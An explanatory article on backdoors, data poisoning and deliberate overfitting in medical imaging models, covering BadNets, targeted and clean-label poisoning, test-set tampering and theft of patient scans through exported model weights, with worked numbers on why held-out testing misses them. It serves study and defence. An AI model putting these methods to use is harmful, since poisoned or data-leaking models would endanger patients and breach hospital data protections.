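# Backdoors and deliberate overfitting in the training of medical AI systems

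## How a medical AI model is trained, tested and released

A backdoor in a medical AI model is behaviour that the model learns during training and that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. Deliberate overfitting means intentionally making a model fit its training data too closely, either to make it perform worse on new patients or to store patients' records inside it. Both result from training-time compromise, an unauthorised change to the training environment that alters the finished model. The training environment is everything used to produce a model: data stores, labelling tools, code, software libraries, pretrained weights from earlier models, computers and user accounts.

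Where such a change can enter depends on how developers build these models. In an invented example, a company wants to sell a classifier that reads a chest X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. Two hospitals have agreed to supply the images.

### Collecting, labelling and splitting the images

Staff at the two hospitals export 50,000 X-rays from the Picture Archiving and Communication System, where a radiology department keeps its scans, and remove names and record numbers. An analyst at the company then removes duplicates and unreadable images. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that manufacturers document the sites and dates of data collection and the rules for excluding records.

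Each image then needs a label. The company hires a contractor whose radiologists mark every X-ray "pneumonia" or "clear", and about a third are marked as pneumonia. These labels serve as the reference standard, the best available account of what each patient really had. The FDA recommends that annotators work without seeing each other's answers and that the manufacturer have a plan for correcting wrong labels. *StealthMark* (2026), a paper on proving who owns a medical imaging model, notes that clinicians annotate the data and judge clinical value while engineers separately design and train the model, and that this separation, in a long and distributed pipeline, gives third parties opportunities to interfere. An engineer who cannot read an X-ray is unlikely to spot a deliberately wrong label.

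Next the company divides the images into 35,000 for training, 5,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. The engineers train the model on the training set and use the tuning set to compare a few candidate versions. The company uses the test set to estimate how the finished model will perform, so this set is never used in training and the engineers should have no access to it. Machine-learning researchers often call the tuning set the "validation" set, but the FDA avoids that usage in its glossary of digital health terms because "validation" has a legal meaning for medical devices.

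The data has to be split into training and test sets by patient rather than by image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, which came from 30,805 patients, an average of about 3.6 each. Splitting these images at random would put many of the same patients in both sets, and the model could then score well partly by recognising them.

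### Training and the choice of a checkpoint

The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is a loop. The network calculates scores for a small batch of images, and a loss function turns the distance between scores and labels into a single number. For a yes-or-no task the usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

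Here $y$ is 1 for a pneumonia label and 0 for a clear one, and $p$ is the network's score. A pneumonia image with a score of 0.9 costs 0.11; the same image with a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. The training code works out, for every weight $w$, which direction would lower the average loss on the batch, and takes a small step that way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the process repeats with the next batch. Nothing in this loop is specific to medicine. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images and labels provided, regardless of who supplied them or why.

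Developers seldom train a model's weights from scratch. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, pretrained their model on 224,316 X-rays of adults and then adapted it with 4,172 X-rays of children. The invented company similarly starts with a pretrained model from a public download site, so people it doesn't know have influenced its product before it trains on any hospital images. Training also depends on random numbers, which determine the order of the images, the small crops and rotations that the code applies to them, and the initial values of any new weights. Changing the seed (the number from which the random number generator starts) normally produces a slightly different model, even with the same data and code.

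At intervals the code saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment. The engineers compare the checkpoints on the tuning set. Their results, also invented, look like this:

| Passes through the training set | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on tuning images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 85% | 1 point |
| 20 | 93% | 90% | 3 points |
| 60 | 99% | 84% | 15 points |

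The last row shows ordinary overfitting. The FDA glossary describes this as learning the training data too thoroughly, including its noise, so that a model performs very well on that data but poorly on new data. The last column shows the generalisation gap, which is the difference between performance on the training data and on new data. The engineers pick the checkpoint from pass 20 because it performs best on images that were not used to set its weights, although its gap is not the smallest.

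In medicine, the "noise" a model learns is often a consistent pattern that comes from how the images were taken rather than from the disease. The FDA warns that models can learn features specific to one scanner or clinic, and gives the example of skin photographs in which a ruler lies beside the melanomas. If one of the two hospitals X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, the network can lower its loss by recognising images from that machine. The tuning images contain the same pattern, so the gap between training and tuning results stays small and the problem doesn't show up in the table.

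### Testing, external validation and release

Accuracy is a poor measure of a model's performance when a disease is rare. If one in ten X-rays in an emergency department shows pneumonia, a model that labels every image clear is right 90 per cent of the time. Developers therefore report sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag.

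How many sick patients a model catches and how many false alarms it raises both depend on its threshold, the score at which it flags a patient. Suppose three patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without it get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model catches two of the three sick patients and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 lets it catch all three, still with one false alarm. At 0.65 there are no false alarms, but the model misses the patient with pneumonia who scored 0.4.

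AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The six patients above form nine such pairs. The sick patient scores higher in eight, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

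*Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* reports an AUROC of 0.923, a sensitivity of 95.4 per cent and a specificity of 66.0 per cent for a commercial product tested on 948 emergency patients with breathlessness. Those percentages and the study's predictive values imply that the software missed about 26 of roughly 560 patients with pneumonia and flagged about 130 of the roughly 390 without it, a false alarm rate of one in three despite an AUROC above 0.9.

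The company's 10,000 test images come from the same scanners, staff and neighbourhoods as the training set. External validation means testing a model on patients from sites that supplied none of its development data. The FDA says test data should generally come from such sites, and that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions, trained on different combinations of the institutions, and found that performance varied with the site.

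A model's performance can drop even on new patients from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 classifier whose AUROC fell from 0.76 on its original test images to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a longer stretch of the pandemic. To look for the reason, they retrained the model, fine-tuned it and redrew the original training split 200 times. No attacker was involved, so a disappointing result on new patients is weak evidence of sabotage, and anyone who damages a model on purpose can expect the damage to be mistaken for an ordinary failure to generalise.

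The invented classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on the company's test set and 0.91 at three outside hospitals. The company settles on a threshold, locks the model so that the same input always gives the same output, and sends the file to customers. The FDA wants to know of any difference between the version tested and the version sold, because it is concerned that developers might adjust a model after seeing the test data. Such a difference matters just as much for security, since the test results don't apply to a file that somebody swapped in afterwards.

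### Changing the model during training, or the image afterwards

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could take 200 pneumonia images from the 35,000 training images, put a small bright square in the corner of each, and label them "clear". The square predicts the label perfectly in those images, so the loop described above adjusts the network to use it. The resulting model has a backdoor, with the square as its trigger.

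Two numbers describe how well this works. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them as probabilities over the test set:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y] \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

The model is $f$, an image is $x$ with the correct label $y$, $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added, and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the answer the attacker wants. Suppose clean accuracy falls from 90 to 89.8 per cent, a change that a different random seed could easily produce, and the model labels 480 out of 500 pneumonia X-rays clear when the square is added. The attack success rate is then 96 per cent. This calculation should include only pneumonia images. The formula as written covers the whole test set, in which most X-rays are clear to begin with and would be labelled clear with or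 without the square, so a model without a backdoor would also appear to have an attack success rate of well over half.

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, separates attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from those that change its answers on a few. Poisoning of the first kind is cruder and usually shows up in standard metrics, because accuracy collapses. Deliberate overfitting, which the FDA's draft also lists among cyber risks, may or may not show up in testing. A held-out test can expose the damage if the held-out patients differ enough from the training set, but a model can store records without losing accuracy.

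Attacks on training differ from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model alone and alters an input after release. A few carefully chosen changes to the pixels of one X-ray can flip the answer of a model that its makers trained honestly. Evasion takes new work for the images being attacked, whereas a compromise made during training reaches every hospital that installs the model. NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, since someone must plant the trigger and someone must later present it. If the trigger occurs naturally in a hospital, such as the markings of one make of scanner or a trait of one group of patients, the attacker may not need to present it and can wait for it to appear.

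### Who can reach what

NIST lists the training data, labels, model weights and source code as things an attacker might control. It counts the random number generator and third-party libraries as part of the source code. The access points for the X-ray classifier are as follows.

| Access point | What a change there can do | Who has access in the normal course of work |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records and images | Add or alter training examples | Hospital staff; the vendor's data analysts |
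| Labels | Teach the wrong answer for chosen images | The labelling contractor; hospital clinicians |
| Code and libraries | Alter the data, the loss or the weights while training runs | The vendor's engineers; outside authors of libraries; the cloud operator |
| Pretrained weights | Bring in a backdoor older than the project | The publisher of the pretrained model; the operator of the download site |
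| Random numbers | Change the order of the images or the starting weights | The vendor's engineers; the cloud operator |
| Saved checkpoints | Put a different model in place of the honest one | The vendor's engineers; the cloud operator |

Hospital staff have the narrowest access and are probably the largest group. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) focuses on radiology technicians, data analysts, research coordinators and others who handle training data in their jobs but have no access to the code or the training machines. In its hypothetical opening scenario, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a set of a million. A reviewer who opened 1,000 of those images at random would have only about a one-in-five chance of seeing a poisoned one. The paper presents its cases as threat modelling, and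 none is based on a documented incident.

The vendor's engineers and the cloud operator are fewer, but they can tamper with the model without touching the data. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with backdoors in AI systems generally, describes a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate weights with it. The records, labels and code in the official run would all still be in order. An outside intruder starts with no access but can steal an account and reach whatever rows of the table its owner could. Outsiders don't always need to break in, though. NIST notes that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training, and the company in the example downloaded its starting weights from a public site.

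A test set from honest hospitals will catch some of these changes and miss others. The remaining questions are which changes get through release testing and which checks find them.

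## The first backdoors, 2017, and why testing missed them

Two research groups independently published backdoor attacks on image-recognition networks in 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied an attacker who trains the model on somebody else's behalf. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied a much less powerful attacker, who can only add a few images to the training set. Neither group used medical data, and demonstrations on scans and patient records came later. Both groups tested their models as a developer would before release, on held-out images without the trigger, and the accuracy figures mostly gave no sign of the backdoor.

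### Outsourced training

Training a large network in 2017 could take weeks on many processors, so developers often sent the job to a cloud company. In the first BadNets setting, a customer sends a trainer the training images and the design of the network (the number, type and size of its layers). The trainer returns the weights. The customer measures the model's accuracy on held-out images that the trainer has never seen, and accepts the model if it reaches an agreed level. A malicious trainer therefore has to produce a model that passes this test but gives wrong answers when the trigger is present.

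Gu and colleagues had to create the backdoor by changing only the network's weights. The customer chose the design and would notice an added second network that looked for the trigger and overrode the first network's answer. Gu and colleagues therefore poisoned the training data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. In some runs they also had to adjust the learning rate or the batch size, which a malicious trainer is free to do.

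Their first trial used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary MNIST image. In one version, the network was trained to read a triggered 0 as a 1, a triggered 1 as a 2, and so on. The backdoored network's average error on clean digits was 0.48 per cent, against 0.50 per cent for an honestly trained network, and the attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. It still worked when triggered images made up only 10 per cent of the training set.

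The second trial used photographs of American traffic signs, which the network had to find and sort into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the network to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate on stop signs |
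|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three backdoored models had average accuracy close to the honestly trained network's, and Gu and colleagues concluded that they would pass validation. However, accuracy on speed-limit signs was 3.6 to 12 percentage points lower. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious of at least the bomb model, but customers who outsource training usually have no honestly trained network for comparison.

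The trigger also worked outside the dataset. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

### A downloaded model adapted to a new task

In the second setting, the victim downloads a pretrained model and adapts it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs and, acting as an unsuspecting user, adapted it to classify Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers, the early part of the network that picks out shapes and textures, and retrained the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The Swedish signs fell into five categories instead of three, so an instruction such as "call it a speed limit" no longer had an exact equivalent. The backdoor could still reduce accuracy when the trigger appeared.

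The backdoor partly survived adaptation to Swedish signs. The adapted network classified 74.9 per cent of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7 per cent for a network adapted from a model without a backdoor. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, to 61.6 per cent, and the other network's by 2.5 points, to 70.2 per cent. The effect was much stronger before adaptation. An American network that the researchers had trained to give random wrong answers when the trigger was present classified only 1.3 per cent of triggered signs correctly.

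An attacker can strengthen the backdoor before publishing the model. The researchers had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons. Multiplying by 20 reduced accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1 per cent and on clean signs to 68.3 per cent. The average drop of 25 per cent in the paper's abstract seems to refer to this strengthened version, whose accuracy on triggered signs is about 25 points below that of the network without the backdoor. Multiplying by 100 reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 30.8 per cent, but also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 59.4 per cent, which a user would be more likely to notice.

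The researchers also looked at how people obtained pretrained models. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source, listed 39 models. Developers can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file, so that users can check that they downloaded the right file. Twenty-two pages linked from the Zoo gave no hash, and for one well-known model the published hash did not match the file. The researchers suspected that an innocent update had caused the mismatch, which none of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned.

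### Why one network can do both jobs

The attacker's two aims fit into a single formula. Let $D$ be the clean training examples and $P$ the images to which the attacker adds the trigger. The other symbols are those used earlier, with $f_w$ for the model with weights $w$:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_w(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in P} L\big(f_w(T(x)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

The first sum is the loss on clean examples and the second is the loss on triggered ones. Once the triggered images are in the training set with the attacker's labels, the ordinary training loop includes the second sum in the total without any extra code.

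The earlier X-ray example shows how much a network can reduce its training loss by learning the trigger. If it ignores the bright square and gives each of the 200 mislabelled pneumonia images a score of 0.9, each image adds 2.30 to the loss, or about 460 in total. If it learns the square and gives them 0.1, the total falls to about 21. Averaged over all 35,000 training images, the reduction is only 0.013 per image, but no clean image contains the square, so learning it need not make any other prediction worse.

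A simpler model shows how testing can miss a backdoor. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The corner pixel is zero in every clean MNIST image, so its weight has no effect on clean scores. An attacker can make that weight large enough to change the answer when the pixel is lit, without changing any answer on the clean test set.

Manoj and Blum (2021) formalized this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define the memorization capacity of a type of model as the number of separate groups of inputs, none occurring in ordinary data, that it can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates their main result, that a backdoor attack can meet the attacker's goals exactly when the capacity for triggered inputs is above zero.

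In the cases that Manoj and Blum analyse, the number of triggered examples sufficient for an attack depends on how flexible the model is and how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be. It does not depend on the number of clean examples, so collecting more of them does not dilute the attack. The proofs assume that there are two classes, that the model can represent a perfect classifier, and that training finds the best fit to the data. Real medical labels contain mistakes and real training is approximate, so the theory is better for explaining why backdoors are possible than for predicting how many images an attack would need.

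*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) also gives experimental evidence for the spare capacity. The researchers reproduced three backdoors, in networks for faces, speech and traffic signs, then removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs. Attack success fell sharply only after they had removed between 68 and 82 per cent of the neurons. Accuracy on clean inputs was still close to the original, so most of that layer contributed little to the official task. But a backdoor doesn't strictly need idle neurons. The same researchers built one that used the same neurons for clean and triggered behaviour, and it survived this kind of pruning.

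### An attacker who can only add data

The malicious trainer in BadNets controls everything except the design of the network and the held-out test. Chen and colleagues asked what an insider on a data-collection team could do without knowing the model, seeing the rest of the training data or changing the training process. Their target was a face-recognition network trained on roughly 600,000 images of 1,283 people. When trained on clean data, it identified 97.83 per cent of test images correctly.

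In the smallest attack, the researchers made five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph and labelled them as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the trained network identified the original photograph and all 20 fresh noisy copies as the wrong person. Test accuracy ranged from 97.50 to 97.85 per cent, and some poisoned networks did marginally better than the one trained on clean data.

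A backdoor that works for anybody takes more images. After training with 57 added pictures of various people wearing a particular pair of sunglasses, all labelled as the target person, the system identified about 90 per cent of faces with those glasses digitally added as the target. The attacker could also make the glasses faint in the training images, so that a reviewer might miss them, and fully visible when using the backdoor. With 57 images, this worked for purple sunglasses but only 7.25 per cent of the time for large black-framed glasses. With 577 images, every pattern tested in this way succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Other glasses did not set off the backdoor, so a tester would be unlikely to find it by trying accessories at random.

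Fifty-seven images are fewer than one in 10,000 of the training set, but they are a larger share of the images from which the network learns the target, because the average person in the collection has only about 470. An X-ray classifier with two classes has thousands of images in each, so the face-recognition numbers may not apply to it directly.

The researchers also tested real glasses on five friends, photographing each from five angles. For two of them, sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every photograph after the attacker had added 40 images to the training data, 20 of them showing the other four friends in the same pair. For the other three, even 200 added images did not bring the success rate to 100 per cent. Physical triggers were feasible but less reliable than digital ones.

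### What a held-out test can see

Gu and colleagues noted that a validation set made up only of clean images cannot reveal a backdoor. A real test set might contain the trigger by accident, so it is worth working out how much that helps. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in 1 of 100,000 patients and the developer tests the model on 5,000. The probability that none of them has it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000}\approx e^{-0.05}\approx 0.95$$

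If one such patient turns up and the model gets that patient wrong, accuracy changes by 1/5,000, or 0.02 percentage points. Chance has a far larger effect, since the result for a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent typically varies by about 0.4 points on a random sample of 5,000 patients. The developer would need roughly 300,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with the trigger.

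More common triggers are easier to include in a test but not necessarily easier to notice:

| Trigger occurs in | Expected number among 5,000 | Chance of none | Average loss of accuracy if the model gets all of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.001 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.01 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.1 points |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | almost zero | 1 point |

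If the trigger appears in 1 in 1,000 cases, the test set almost certainly includes it, but the drop in accuracy is well within normal variation. To find the backdoor, somebody would have to examine about 500 wrong answers and notice what five of them had in common. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally, as Gu and colleagues did by placing bright pixels in the normally dark corner of MNIST images. Testing on ordinary patients will not reveal such a trigger, however many are included. External validation has the same weakness unless the trigger happens to be common at one of the outside hospitals.

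### What has changed since 2017

The 2017 attacks used one fixed pattern and wrong labels. The 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues describes many ways to avoid both. The trigger can now be a slight warping of the whole image, a natural-looking reflection, or a faint signal spread across the image's frequencies. Some methods generate a different trigger for every image, so there is no repeated pattern to search for. In "clean-label" attacks, the poisoned images keep labels that a human reviewer would accept as correct, but the attacker changes each image so that the network's internal representation of it is misleading. The drawbacks are that clean-label attacks usually take more computation or more knowledge of the model, and that triggers that are harder to see are often easier to destroy by resizing, cropping or rephotographing the image.

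Attackers also have more places to intervene. The survey covers edited weight files, pretrained models that pass a backdoor on to several later tasks, and attacks that flip bits in a computer's memory. Some bit-flipping attacks need to change only one bit to activate or create the backdoor, and the change can happen after the model has passed its tests. The targets now include networks that locate objects, outline them pixel by pixel, or interpret video.

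Detection methods have also improved, and they work best on attacks like those of 2017. Abbasi and colleagues say that poisoned examples with wrong labels are often the easiest kind to find, although some can still go undetected in large or noisy datasets. They found no class of defence that protects against every kind of backdoor, and they criticise many published defences for not being tested enough against attackers who know how the defence works.

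## Deliberate overfitting, 2017 to 2026

Deliberate overfitting, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger. A saboteur may use it to produce a model that does well in development but fails on new patients, and a data thief may use it to store patient records in a working model and take them out of a protected environment.

The crudest sabotage is to train the model for too long, but testing it on untampered held-out images would expose this, as the tuning images did for the pass-60 checkpoint in the X-ray example. To avoid detection, the saboteur has to alter either the training images or the company's test images.

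### Planting a false shortcut

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied "delusive" attacks, in which an attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled training images so that the trained model does badly on unaltered ones. The attacker's problem has two layers:

$$\max_{\hat D}\; R\big(f_{\hat D},\,D\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad f_{\hat D}=\arg\min_{f} R\big(f,\,\hat D\big)$$

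$D$ is the original data, $\hat D$ is the altered version and $R$ is the average loss. The attacker may move each image by at most a small distance $\epsilon$ but may not change its label, so the labels all stay correct and checking them doesn't reveal the attack. The developer then trains a model to minimize the loss on $\hat D$, and the attacker chooses the alterations to maximize that model's loss on $D$.

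The paper uses a simple statistical model to show why tiny changes are enough. Each patient has one strong feature, which averages 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, and $d$ weak features, which average only $\eta$ and −$\eta$. Every feature also varies randomly from patient to patient, here with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier multiplies each feature by its average in sick patients and adds up the results. If its weights are $w$ and the true averages are $\mu$, its accuracy is

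$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.01, that there are 10,000 weak features, and that the attacker may shift each of them by 0.02, a fiftieth of its standard deviation. The attacker can either reverse the weak features, so that they point to the wrong answer, or strengthen them to three times their real value. The formula then gives these results:

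| Training data | Accuracy on a held-out part of the same data | Accuracy on new, unaltered patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92% | 92% |
| Weak features reversed | 92% | 50% |
| Weak features strengthened | 99.9% | 90% |

Each feature changes too little to notice, but the classifier adds up 10,000 of them. Tao and colleagues prove that, in their model, reversing the features always does more damage than strengthening them. Strengthening them is closer to the shortcuts that developers already worry about, such as the marks of one X-ray machine, because the classifier relies too heavily on a sign that looks dependable only in the development data.

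Real networks can fail just as badly. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) report results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One large network classified 95.4 per cent of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training, but only 10.4 per cent, about the rate of guessing, after training on images altered to cause such failures. The accuracy of a much simpler network fell only from 58.1 to 57.6 per cent. The attack's strength therefore depends on the network, and these experiments don't show how strong it would be on X-rays.

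The 2021 paper proposes adversarial training as a defence. For each training image, the code searches for the small change that would most increase the current network's error, and then trains the network on the changed image. This works against altered training data because every original image lies within $\epsilon$ of its altered version, so a network that gives the right answer everywhere within that distance of the altered image also gets the original right. The proof holds only if the defender allows for changes at least as large as the attacker's. Adversarial training also usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, which a hospital might not accept in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen. In experiments on photographs and house numbers, the defence withstood six practical attacks.

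### Why external validation catches a shortcut but misses a backdoor

In an invented case involving the company with 50,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals, an analyst who receives the images adds a faint stripe pattern to every pneumonia image before anyone divides them into training, tuning and test sets. The company then splits the images randomly by patient, as it should, but the pattern ends up in all three sets and predicts the label perfectly in each.

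The network learns the stripes because using them lowers the loss more reliably than using cloudy patches in a lung. On the company's 10,000 test images, it flags 98 per cent of the 3,300 pneumonia patients and correctly clears 99 per cent of the other 6,700. Accuracy is 98.7 per cent and the generalisation gap is close to zero.

At three outside hospitals, where nobody has added stripes, the model flags only 300 of 1,000 pneumonia patients but still clears 99 per cent of the 2,000 patients without pneumonia. Its accuracy of 76 per cent makes it look more useful than it is, because a model that cleared every patient would have scored 67 per cent.

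| Model | Accuracy on the company's test set | Accuracy at outside hospitals | Effect of adding the attacker's mark to a new pneumonia image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 86% | None |
| Trained with the stripe shortcut | 98.7% | 76% | The model usually gets it right |
| Trained with the bright-square backdoor | 89.8% | 86% | The model usually calls it clear |

No new patient has the mark until an attacker adds it. Testing on patients from other hospitals therefore exposes the shortcut model, which fails when the mark is missing, but not the backdoored model, which fails when the mark is present.

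External validation can show that the model fails but not why. A careful saboteur would add the stripes to perhaps a third of the pneumonia images, so that the network also learned some real signs of disease. The in-house result would then look less perfect, and performance would drop less elsewhere. A company could easily mistake this smaller drop for an ordinary failure to generalise, like the one Shenouda and colleagues studied. Comparing the training files with the originals in the hospitals' archives would reveal the sabotage, because the originals have no stripes.

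### Tampering with the test images

If the images from the outside hospitals also pass through the analyst's hands, the analyst can doctor those too. The 2020 paper describes a particularly effective way to do so. Tao and colleagues did the reverse of evasion and changed images that a bad model got wrong so that it got them right. For a model $f$ and an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, they looked for an altered image $x'$ such that

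$$f(x)\neq y,\qquad f(x')=y,\qquad \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon$$

They call the result a hypocritical example. The label is still correct, and in their main experiments no colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A reviewer who checked the test set would find real images with the right labels.

Altering the test images greatly raised the networks' scores. One network, trained on photographs with random labels, got 9.8 per cent of the unaltered test images right and 100 per cent of the altered ones. A small untrained network went from 8.6 to 99.6 per cent, although a larger untrained one reached only 40.6 per cent. The network whose accuracy had dropped to 10.4 per cent after training on altered images also scored 100 per cent on altered test images. Testing may therefore fail to reveal even an attack that ruins a model's general accuracy, if the attacker can also alter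 the test data.

An attacker wouldn't need a perfect score, which would look odd. Suppose a model classifies 8,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and the company requires 9,000. The attacker could meet the requirement by altering 1,000 of the misclassified images, leaving 90% of the test set unchanged.

The method is demanding for the attacker, who needs a copy of the model to calculate each change from its weights, and then a chance to alter the test images before the test. A company that recorded a hash of every test image on arrival, and kept the list away from the development team, would notice any later change. Making the model itself resistant is less dependable. Tao and colleagues tried several forms of adversarial training and a network designed to resist small changes, and found that these reduced the risk but left much of it.

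### Storing training records in a working model

An attacker who uses a model to steal its training data has no reason to damage the model, because the data owner would not release one that failed its tests. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) examined how much training data a model could carry and still pass those tests. In the paper's scenario, the attacker supplies the training code, and the data owner runs it on a secure machine with no outside connection, checks the model's accuracy and then releases the model. The attacker never sees the training, but later gets either the model's weights or only the ability to send it inputs and read its answers.

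The researchers tested four ways of storing data. One overwrites the last few binary digits of each weight, which contribute almost nothing to accuracy. Another adds a term to the loss function that pulls the weights towards the brightness values of chosen training images, and a third uses a similar term to control whether each weight is positive or negative. The fourth leaves the training procedure unchanged and adds artificial images whose labels encode the stolen data. The network memorises these labels, and the attacker later reads them back by submitting the same images.

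The results below are for a network that classified faces as male or female. After normal training, it was right 97.44 per cent of the time. The error is the average difference in brightness between the original and recovered images, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Where the data is stored | Amount recovered | Error | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digits of the weights | 9.2 million bits, enough for about 460 uncompressed faces | None | −0.11 points |
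| Size of the weights | 200 faces | 15.0 | −0.16 points |
| Sign of the weights | 25 faces | 0.15 | +0.01 points |
| Labels of artificial images | 17 faces | 11.4 | −0.50 points |

Nobody would reject a model over differences this small. Losses were larger on some harder tasks, reaching 2 to 4 points for a network that had to tell 530 people apart.

Only the fourth method works when the attacker cannot see the weights, so it matters to a hospital that keeps its model on its own servers and sells only the answers. The method is slow because each yes-or-no answer reveals only one bit. Each face had 2,500 pixels at four bits per pixel, so the attacker needed 10,000 queries per face. At the same four bits per pixel, an X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would take about 4.2 million queries, and the training set would need as many artificial images. Text takes far fewer queries. The researchers encoded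 the first hundred words of a film review in 1,700 yes-or-no answers, and the opening lines of a clinical note would presumably take about as many.

This is literally overfitting, since the network memorises the artificial images perfectly and they contain nothing general to learn. But the generalisation gap is measured on real images, where it stays normal, so a data owner is more likely to notice the extra training examples. For the 17 faces, there were three times as many artificial images as real ones.

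### Getting medical scans out of a data lake

The weights in the face experiment had room for just over a megabyte. An abdominal CT scan with 100 slices of 512 by 512 pixels takes up about 52 megabytes before compression. A thief who wants scans therefore needs a bigger model, better compression or both.

*Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2022) describes an attack on a data lake, a protected store where outside researchers may train models on hospital data but may not export the data. The attacker is an approved researcher, or someone who has stolen an approved researcher's account, and asks to export a trained model. The model has an encoder, which compresses each scan into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the scan from its code. Another branch, attached to the encoder, outlines the liver or a brain tumour, so the model can also perform the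 task for which the researcher was given access. The exported file contains the decoder, the outlining branch and the codes, which are stored among the weights as extra entries.

The researchers measured the quality of the stolen images by peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{full brightness range}}{\text{root-mean-square error}}\right)$$

The CT scans reached about 40 decibels, which means that the typical error was 1 per cent of the brightness range, and the brain scans reached about 38. Li and colleagues note that high quality for medical images of this type usually means more than 60, but the copies were good enough to train on. A liver-outlining network trained on stolen scans had a Dice score (the overlap between two outlines, where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.926, against 0.928 for one trained on the originals. The exported model's own branch scored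 only 0.866. Li and colleagues thought this plausible enough to satisfy a data owner, though an owner who had trained a standard network for comparison would have had reason to question it.

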